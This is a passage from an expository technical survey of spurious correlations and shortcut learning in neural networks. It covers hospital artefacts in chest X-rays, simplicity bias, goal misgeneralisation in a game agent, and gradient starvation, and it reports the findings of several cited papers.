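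A dataset artefact is a link created by the way the data was collected. If only the waterbird photographs carried the photographer's signature, the link between the signature and waterbirds would be an artefact. The link between waterbirds and water backgrounds also exists outside the dataset, because waterbirds spend more time near water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls these two kinds of link sampling-induced and world-induced, and both can mislead a model.

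A feature is simple if a network learns it easily, whether or not it is spurious. Redness is simple, but it is a core feature for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. The same survey objects to a formal definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) that requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious feature can match the label perfectly in the training data, as the background did in the photographs of birds.

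### A hospital's metal token

The best-known medical case is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

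Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for over 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and heat maps showed that it responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heat maps came from this network, though several later accounts, including Bell and Wang's, attribute the finding to the pneumonia network. Removing the token would probably not have helped much, since most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify its source.

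The better evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a feature comes from an experiment that varied only the rate of pneumonia at each source. Each training cohort had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
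| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The token is spurious under the causal and counterfactual definitions, because moving it doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia. It is also spurious if the designer wanted a diagnosis based on the lungs. Its status is less clear under the stability definition. Mount Sinai's images did show more pneumonia, and the token could continue to improve the predictions of a program used only at these two hospitals, as long as their patients stayed the same. There is no reason to expect the link to hold at a third hospital.

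Chest tubes are a harder case. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Tests at other hospitals might not expose this, since doctors there use the same treatment. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network may generalise well and still have little clinical use, because a patient arriving in an emergency department doesn't have a tube yet. The link between tube and collapse is stable across hospitals but not across stages of treatment, and deciding which comparison matters requires knowing what the network is for.

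### When the label causes the feature

A chest tube and a cloudy patch on the lung are both consequences of disease. If only causes of the label were core features, almost everything a radiologist looks for would be spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) does restrict invariant features to the label's direct causes, on the grounds that the probability of the label given those causes stays the same when someone intervenes on anything except the label.

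Effects of the label don't have this property. Suppose a cloudy patch appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the patch has an 82% probability of having pneumonia. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the probability is 10%. The probability of the patch given the disease stays fixed, so the patch is an equally good sign of disease at both hospitals. A stability test that looked only at the probability of disease given the patch would still reject it.

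Veitch and colleagues therefore treat the two causal directions separately. If the label causes the input, as disease causes the appearance of an X-ray, a counterfactually invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same label. If the input causes the label, and the label and Z share a common cause but the sample was not selected on them, the output must be independent of Z overall. If Z is the hospital, a perfect detector that outputs 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else has an average output of 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. It meets the first condition but fails the second, so training that enforced the second would penalise its correct predictions. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a predictor can satisfy the appropriate one and still depend on Z.

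### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this weakness to non-robust features, which are patterns in ordinary data that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. These patterns do correlate with the labels in the training distribution, so a network that uses them is not making a mistake about that distribution.

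Under the counterfactual definition, adversarial patterns are spurious, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the pattern is altered. Under the stability definition, whether they are spurious depends on whether the environments include one with an attacker. Anyone who wants networks to classify as people do will also reject these patterns, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks this may be too hasty. Some of the patterns could be real properties that human perception misses. Others could be artefacts of processing, like lens flare in a photograph, which can also be useful for prediction. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts to tell the two apart.

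Later experiments suggest that non-robust features are a mixed group. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some are entangled with patterns that people recognise, and distinguished these from dataset artefacts that are independent of such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features remain useful under training methods that don't use labels, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. They mostly did not, and the paper calls them shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is evidence against treating them as properties of the objects, though a feature that one method can't exploit may still predict the label reliably.

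### Single words

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) proposed a much stricter standard for language. A competency problem is a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ, and any departure from 0.5 is spurious. A film review containing "amazing" is usually favourable, but a competent reader does not judge the review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

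Gardner and colleagues also modelled how such departures arise. In their model, the people collecting examples draw from a balanced source, but discard an example with word i and a negative label with probability rᵢ, and then draw again. Among the remaining examples with that word, the proportion of positive ones is 1/(2 − rᵢ), which is 67% when rᵢ is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this imbalance, but it makes smaller ones detectable. A test that requires a deviation of z standard errors detects an imbalance when the proportion of positive examples exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where n is the number of times the word occurs. At z = 5, this threshold is 75% for 100 occurrences and 52.5% for 10,000.

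Eisenstein (2022) objected in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this standard treats very different words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

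He showed with a small artificial grammar that neither criterion implies the other. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the name of the food predicts the sentiment even though changing it would not alter the sentiment. Now suppose that half the sentences of each sentiment contain a negation. Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts anything by itself, but changing either one reverses the meaning. Words in real datasets are very rarely this balanced, so nearly all of them fail Gardner and colleagues' standard. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) goes further, with an argument that has no obvious stopping point: if single words are spurious, some combinations of words must be too, since a model that can exploit the words can also exploit those combinations.

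Gardner and colleagues reasonably answer that the goal matters. They accept that a program for sorting film reviews should use "amazing", and object to the word only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Their standard is therefore a version of the intent definition for one aim. Eisenstein reaches a similar conclusion, that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without knowledge of the domain.

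### An agent that runs past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward, so the reward takes the place of the label. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different objective from the intended one.

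A success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Varying the coin's position during training helped. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

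The right-hand end is spurious under all four definitions, and the case is unusually clear because the reward is a written rule that anyone can apply to a new level. Two of Langosco and colleagues' other games are less clear. In one, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though this earned no extra reward. Keys do help cause the reward, so they wouldn't count as spurious under the causal definition.

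In the other game, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Because the training reward was both yellow and a line, this choice is a failure only if the designer meant the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Lin and colleagues use an example to turn this ambiguity into a general argument. Each input is a handwritten 0 or 1 in one of two colours, and the label is also 0 or 1. The example has two worlds, A and B, each with two data sources that contribute equally. In world A, the shape determines the label, with random errors in 25% of cases, and the colour then follows the label more closely in one source than in the other. In world B, the colour determines the label, with errors in 15% of cases, and the shape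 follows the label to a degree that differs between the sources.

| Data | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| World A, source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| World A, source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B, source 1 | 80% | 85% |
| World B, source 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, sources mixed | 75% | 85% |

The mixtures are the same in both worlds. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learner that receives the mixture without a record of the sources therefore cannot tell which world it is in, however many examples it gets.

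The difference between worlds A and B appears in a new environment. Suppose the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time there. A rule based on colour is then right 10% of the time in world A and 85% in world B, while one based on shape is right 75% of the time in world A and 10% in world B. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that data from such a process always have an alternative explanation with a different set of invariant features.

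They also built both worlds from real images of digits and measured accuracy after a shift of this kind. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the sources and looks for features for which the best prediction is the same in every source. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) infers the sources from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained network. Learning from failures (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

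| Method | Told the sources? | Accuracy in world A | Accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without the sources failed badly in one world. EIIL has a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, which happens to be true in world A and false in world B, so it looks successful if tested only in world A.

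### What would settle the question

In this example, a record of the sources is enough to identify the spurious feature, because only the other feature keeps the same link to the label in both. The record would not help if the spurious link were equally strong in every source. Lin and colleagues show that information that is easier to get, such as the time or place of each observation, can sometimes replace the record. A more direct method is to intervene by recolouring the digits, running the process that produces the labels again, and seeing whether the labels change. Group labels, which mark the value of the spurious feature on each example, also distinguish the two features, but someone must first decide which feature to mark. For the yellow gem, more data about the training reward would not help, and the designer has to say what the goal was.

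In many practical cases, the two worlds are not equally believable. Nobody who asks for a program to read digits is likely to be in world B, and radiologists know that pneumonia is in the lungs and not in the corner of the picture. Engineers can build such knowledge into a model. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, with its shared weights, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. But this knowledge comes from outside the training data, so it doesn't contradict the argument. It is also missing when nobody has noticed the feature. Zech and colleagues learned only by inspecting images by hand that one department's scanners stored X-rays with inverted colours, a difference that the network had been able to use.

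Simplicity is a weaker guide than prior knowledge. A preference for simple rules would lead to the same feature in both worlds, because the training data are the same, and that feature would be wrong in one of them. The preference helps when the core feature is the simpler one, but in the photographs of birds, a patch of blue water is probably easier for a network to detect than the shape of a bill.

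## Why an easily extracted feature can beat a more predictive one

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature such as blue water. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature and use it. The two are hard to vary separately in real photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set each one independently.

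### Two features with adjustable strength

Each artificial example starts with a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. This equals Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. Among examples with the same label, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

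The model receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. Raising it makes the feature a larger part of the input but leaves its sign alone, so predictivity stays the same. The other way to change availability is nesting, in which a feature passes through several layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters the input. The more layers there are, the more the model has to undo to recover the feature.

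A model that uses the shortcut feature is not necessarily making a mistake, since even the best classifier may use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the optimal classifier. They tested both on 900 probes, which cover a grid of 30 values of z_s and 30 of z_c. If a_s is the share of probes on which the decision matches the sign of z_s, and a_c the share on which it matches the sign of z_c, their measure comes to

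reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|.

A model's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut feature and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a different measure, based on how a model performs on samples where the two features conflict.

The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. The optimal classifier's weights are then proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut feature and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature, which gives these values:

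| Predictivity of the shortcut feature | Optimal weight on z_s | Optimal weight on z_c | Optimal reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.66 | −0.67 |
| 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.82 | −1 |

A feature that is right 78% of the time is useless here because it adds no information to the core feature. If it were right 85% of the time, a network that relied equally on both features would have a shortcut bias of 0.67.

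### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over 10 runs. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut feature even though it was less predictive.

With a shortcut feature of predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks were more biased than shallower ones. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut feature had 32 times the amplification, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks with linear units, which stayed fairly close to the optimal classifier. As expected, when the features had equal amplification, the networks relied more on the less deeply nested one.

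An experiment with pictures made the shortcut feature easier to extract by enlarging it instead of amplifying it. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour was set by the shortcut feature, and a square, whose colour was set by the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area grew from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

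### The kernel argument and its approximations

Hermann and colleagues also tried to derive the bias from the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that describes very wide networks. They split the kernel into its eigenfunctions, the functions of the input that the kernel only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. To get formulas, they assumed that examples with the same label are nearly identical.

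They then rescaled one feature slightly and calculated the alignment between the old and new prediction functions, which is 1 if the two have the same shape. A linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling either feature multiplies that function by a constant, so the alignment stays at 1 and the network is equally insensitive to both features.

For ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation, which has two such eigenfunctions. Rescaling a feature now changes the mixture of the two. The first eight derivatives of the alignment are the same for both features, but the ninth differs, and the difference has the sign of

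α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of α and μ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut feature with a predictivity of 0.85 would need only 1.24 times as much amplification to have the larger product, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times as much.

This formula for the trade-off gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. By the same formulas, doubling the amplification of one of two equally strong features lowers the alignment by less than one part in a million. Such a small effect seems unlikely to explain the large biases in the experiments.

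The linear theorem has a different problem. Its one eigenfunction, written in terms of the hidden numbers, is proportional to α_s²μ_s z_s + α_c²μ_c z_c, which heavily favours the amplified feature, as did the linear model trained on the lake duck alone. Linear networks probably did well in the experiments because a linear model can cancel any amplification by shrinking the corresponding weight, and with thousands of noisy examples only one combination of the two features, the optimal classifier, minimises the squared error. The approximation removes the noise and therefore loses the information needed to identify the right weights.

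Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also consider it risky to assume so little variation, and they analysed linear networks without that assumption. In their model, the training examples form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut feature agrees with the label. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles, the trained network gives cluster k a weight of size

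π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance. With m_k = 1 and V = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. As V approaches zero, both weights approach 1.

So linear networks can depend heavily on a shortcut feature. This is consistent with the experiments, because the formula describes the best linear fit to the training distribution, and a measure that subtracts the optimal linear classifier's reliance would show little or no bias. Linear networks avoid the extra reliance that comes from a feature's availability, but they still rely on spurious features that are predictive in the training data.

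### Extreme simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported a stronger effect in an earlier experiment, where features differed in complexity rather than amplification. Each example consisted of blocks of one number each. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a k-slab block, the two labels occupy k alternating intervals, so a classifier needs k − 1 cuts. The paper defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone.

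One dataset combined a linear block with 49 five-slab blocks, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To find out which blocks a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a block's values between examples, which removed its information about the label. When they shuffled the linear block, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all 49 of the others had no effect on the networks' classifications. The result was the same with one linear block and 249 complex ones. Without the linear block, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard for them to learn.

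Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using a linear feature x₁ that always equals the label y and a three-slab feature x₂ that is 0 for one label and either 1 or −1 for the other. The product yx₁ is 1 for every example, so every example pushes the weights on x₁ the same way. The product yx₂ can be 1, −1 or 0, so the pushes on the weights for x₂ largely cancel. After training, the weights on x₁ are larger than those on x₂ by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

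The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear block was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-slab blocks could give 100%. The networks reached 94% to 95% on test data, and shuffling the noisy block reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions, much as the small linear model used the scratch on the photograph. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, but found no setting that helped.

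Two common remedies also failed. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Here every network ignored the slabs, so their average did too. Adversarial training adds slightly altered inputs to the training data to make a network harder to fool. The networks became somewhat more robust by combining simple features where there were several, but they still ignored the complex ones. Shah and colleagues tested both methods only on their own datasets.

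The same pattern appeared in images that joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck. Four standard networks classified these images entirely by the digit, although one could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks do not always ignore the complex feature so completely. Each of his training images paired a digit with a picture, and the label was the kind of picture. Each digit appeared with only two kinds, so the digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. The trained network used the digit, the simple feature, to narrow the choice to two labels, and the picture, the complex feature, to decide between them. When Du put a 1 next to a picture of a dog, the network answered "cat" 99% of the time. Its overall accuracy on such mixed test images was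 49%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. Du warns that such a clean hierarchy may not be easy to observe outside synthetic data.

### Shading and fine texture

The noisy linear block has a counterpart in real images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine detail, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They trained ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, and removed one frequency band at a time from the test images. Most of the accuracy depended on a few low-frequency bands. For ground surfaces, removing the lowest band alone reduced accuracy by 28%.

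They then trained new networks on images without the lowest frequency bands and tested them on images altered in the same way. In-distribution accuracy rose by up to 10%. An ideal learner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore what it didn't need, so the original networks had evidently relied on the low bands rather than on more useful detail. Low frequencies also carry most of the energy in an image, so they are amplified in roughly Hermann and colleagues' sense.

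Relying on low frequencies also made the networks fragile. Fog, which mainly alters the low bands, cut accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and training without those bands recovered up to 40%. Results on blurred images were mixed, because the networks trained this way depended on the fine detail that blurring removes.

Removing part of the input can reduce overfitting when data are limited, which might also explain the gains in accuracy. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of everyday objects. On galaxy pictures and satellite images, in-distribution accuracy fell by about 1%, so the low bands must have held useful information there, though accuracy on corrupted images still rose by 3% to 7%.

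Large pretrained models varied too. Şirin and colleagues trained a new final layer on top of three of them to classify ground surfaces. Removing the lowest bands improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, left that of the much larger DINOv3 about the same, and sharply reduced that of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. CLIP depended on the low bands, but removing them did not make it use the rest of the image better.

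### From artificial features to photographs

Hermann and colleagues looked for an availability effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures placed on backgrounds of water or land. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. An experiment with photographs of faces, in which the label was "attractive" and the other feature was a smile, gave a similar result.

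This conclusion attributes to availability whatever predictivity does not explain. But the optimal classifier in the comparison is given the correct kind of bird for each picture, while the network had to learn to recognise it from about 1,200 photographs. If the network could do so only 80% of the time, the bird was less predictive for it than the figure of 0.99 suggests, and relying more on the background could have been sensible.

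The better evidence comes from experiments that changed the images directly. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, and they removed patches from the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it. Each change made ResNet-18 rely more on the bird. The background changes also affected a pretrained ResNet-50 with a newly trained final layer, though pretraining reduced the effect of the background. These results on real images agree with the experiment on circles and squares, but they cannot completely separate availability from predictivity. A background with most of its patches missing is harder to identify, so what remains may also be a less reliable guide to the label.

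Lim and colleagues measured predictivity and availability differently, defining availability by how closely a feature aligns with the kernel's largest eigenfunctions. In datasets including Waterbirds, the shortcut features had lower predictivity and higher availability than the core features. Together these results make it likely that availability affects feature use in natural images. Shah and colleagues found networks neglecting complex features completely, but it is much less certain that this happens in natural images, because few natural datasets contain a simple feature and a complex one that each predict the label almost perfectly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) characterises the bias theoretically for general datasets, though only in two-layer networks that start from small weights.

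### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how the input represents each feature. Suppose a model receives the bird c and the background s as two numbers, each +1 or −1. Both are linear features, but the match between them is the product sc, which no linear model can compute from c and s. If the model instead receives s and the match m = sc, the match is linear and the bird is the product sm. The two encodings contain the same information, just as "green" and "grue" can each define the other. Şirin and colleagues saw this dependence in practice. When they reduced the ground-surface images from 224 to 56 pixels across, the contribution of the lowest frequency band rose from 28% to 47%.

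The form of this dependence changes under other definitions of simplicity. For example, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) defines simplicity as having a short description, and predicts that the feature a network favours will change with the amount of training data.

Architecture matters as well as encoding. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the bias to ReLU, an activation function (the nonlinear function inside a network's units). They tested this by using a program to search for better activation functions. For image classification, the search that started from ReLU ended with a slightly smoother version of it and improved accuracy very little. When the networks were given the same images but had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes, the new functions did clearly better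 than ReLU and produced more complex solutions.

On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that tabular data often requires abrupt changes in the output, for instance between one day of the week and the next, and that a bias towards smooth functions makes these changes hard to learn. Applying a separate learned function to each column before passing it to the network worked best, which amounts to learning a better encoding.

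When Du reversed his experiment, making the digit the label and the pictures the misleading feature, the bias favoured the core feature. The network classified 99% of the mixed images correctly and almost entirely ignored the pictures. The digit was also the more predictive feature in this case, so predictivity may explain part of the result. Some engineers strengthen the bias on purpose. *SimBa* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning network that combines several components known to favour simple functions, so that larger networks generalise better. In Teney and colleagues' tests with shortcuts, different activation functions led networks to use different features of the same images, and whether an activation function helped depended on which feature was the core one.

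## How feature preference develops with training time and data

Shah et al. and Hermann et al. mostly measured networks after training had finished. Other researchers have tracked both kinds of feature during training to find out when a network learns each one. The outcome depends on the length of training, the number of examples, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).

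### The first steps

Let q be the share of training examples in the majority groups, where the spurious feature agrees with the label. The others are in the minority groups. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated how fast each feature begins to affect the output of a very wide network, whose gradient kernel stays fixed. They assumed that separate sets of parameters process the two features and that the kernel has the form

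K(x, x′) = β_c yy′ + β_s aa′.

Here y is the label and a the value of the spurious feature, both +1 or −1, and β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features. At the start, every example pushes the output towards its own label equally hard. All the examples agree about the core feature, so its contribution grows at a rate of β_c/2. The minority examples oppose the others about the spurious feature, so its contribution grows at a rate of β_s(2q − 1)/2. The spurious feature therefore gets ahead if

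β_s(2q − 1) > β_c.

The earlier model with inputs (4s, c) had the kernel 16ss′ + cc′, so β_s is 16 and β_c is 1. By this condition, the background affects the output more than the bird does if the two match in more than about 53% of the photographs. The loss then falls from its starting value of 0.69 on the majority groups and rises on the minority groups. This holds only early in training, because the pushes change as the errors change.

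Fazla and Hashemi also checked the condition on a linear model with inputs (β_c y, β_s a), and reported that the minority loss behaved as predicted. But the kernel of that model contains the squares of the two input sizes, so the theory actually predicts a switch at β_s²(2q − 1) = β_c². With q at 0.9, the switch comes at a ratio β_s/β_c of 1.25 under the stated condition and 1.12 under the squared one, a difference that a coarse test could easily miss.

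Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, found a similar pattern in two-layer networks trained with squared error. Early in training, the spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its correlation with the label and to the square of its magnitude. Slightly later, if the minority groups are small and the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its size than the core feature, the output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. For example, if the background is the spurious feature and its relative noise is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1.

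Real networks also learn spurious features earlier than the intended ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour determined nearly all of its output until the second pass through the data. In Fazla and Hashemi's test on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50's output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

### Gradient starvation

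The spurious feature's head start matters because it slows the growth of the core feature. Under the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label, the gradient from each example contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when the network is guessing between two labels, but it falls to 0.02 once the background has raised p to 0.98 for a photograph of a duck on a lake. That photograph then has a twenty-fifth of its earlier influence on every parameter, including those that could have come to detect the duck's bill.

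*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of less frequent ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. We can calculate its size for 100 photographs, 95 of them in the majority groups. Suppose the network has learned only the background, which adds m to the score for the right label on majority photographs and subtracts m on minority ones. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so 1 − p is 1/(1 + e^m) for the majority and 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for the minority.

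| Background's contribution m | Push from the 95 majority photographs | Push from the 5 minority photographs | Total push towards the bird | Net push towards the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 29.2 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.94 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 0 |

The background stops growing when m reaches ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.94 here. By then, the push towards the bird has fallen to 19% of its original size, and half of it comes from the five minority photographs. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, 4q(1 − q), for a network in which one part has fitted the spurious feature as well as possible and the rest has learned nothing yet. When q is 0.99, the factor is about 4%. With no minority examples, m grows without limit and the push towards the bird shrinks towards zero.

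Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect more generally. They took the gradients of a very wide network's output on all the training examples and broke them down into independent directions, each with a strength s. If z_j is the trained network's response to direction j, feature i starves feature j when

dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j at the end of training. They proved that this happens to the weaker of two features when the features are slightly coupled and training uses weight decay. The proof relies on approximations, and its features are directions in the kernel, which need not match anything a person would pick out, such as a background.

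Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this result by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved bands of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the bands, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly, which left a narrow straight gap between the bands. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training didn't help, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different architecture or the Adam optimiser.

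Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, did restore the curved boundary. The penalty discourages very confident answers, so examples the network already classifies correctly keep supplying some gradient. The researchers also point out that starvation can be useful when the strongest feature is as reliable in use as in training, because it keeps the network from learning weak features that would only make it overfit.

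### A proof for a complete network

The calculations so far either hold the kernel fixed or assume that the network has already learned the spurious feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the training of a two-layer ReLU network from random initial weights. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label alone, and no linear model can compute the rule. The third entry is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction q of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

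LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- Phase Ia is very short. Each hidden unit has one weight on the third entry and another that connects the unit to the output, and by the end of the phase these two weights have the same sign in every unit.
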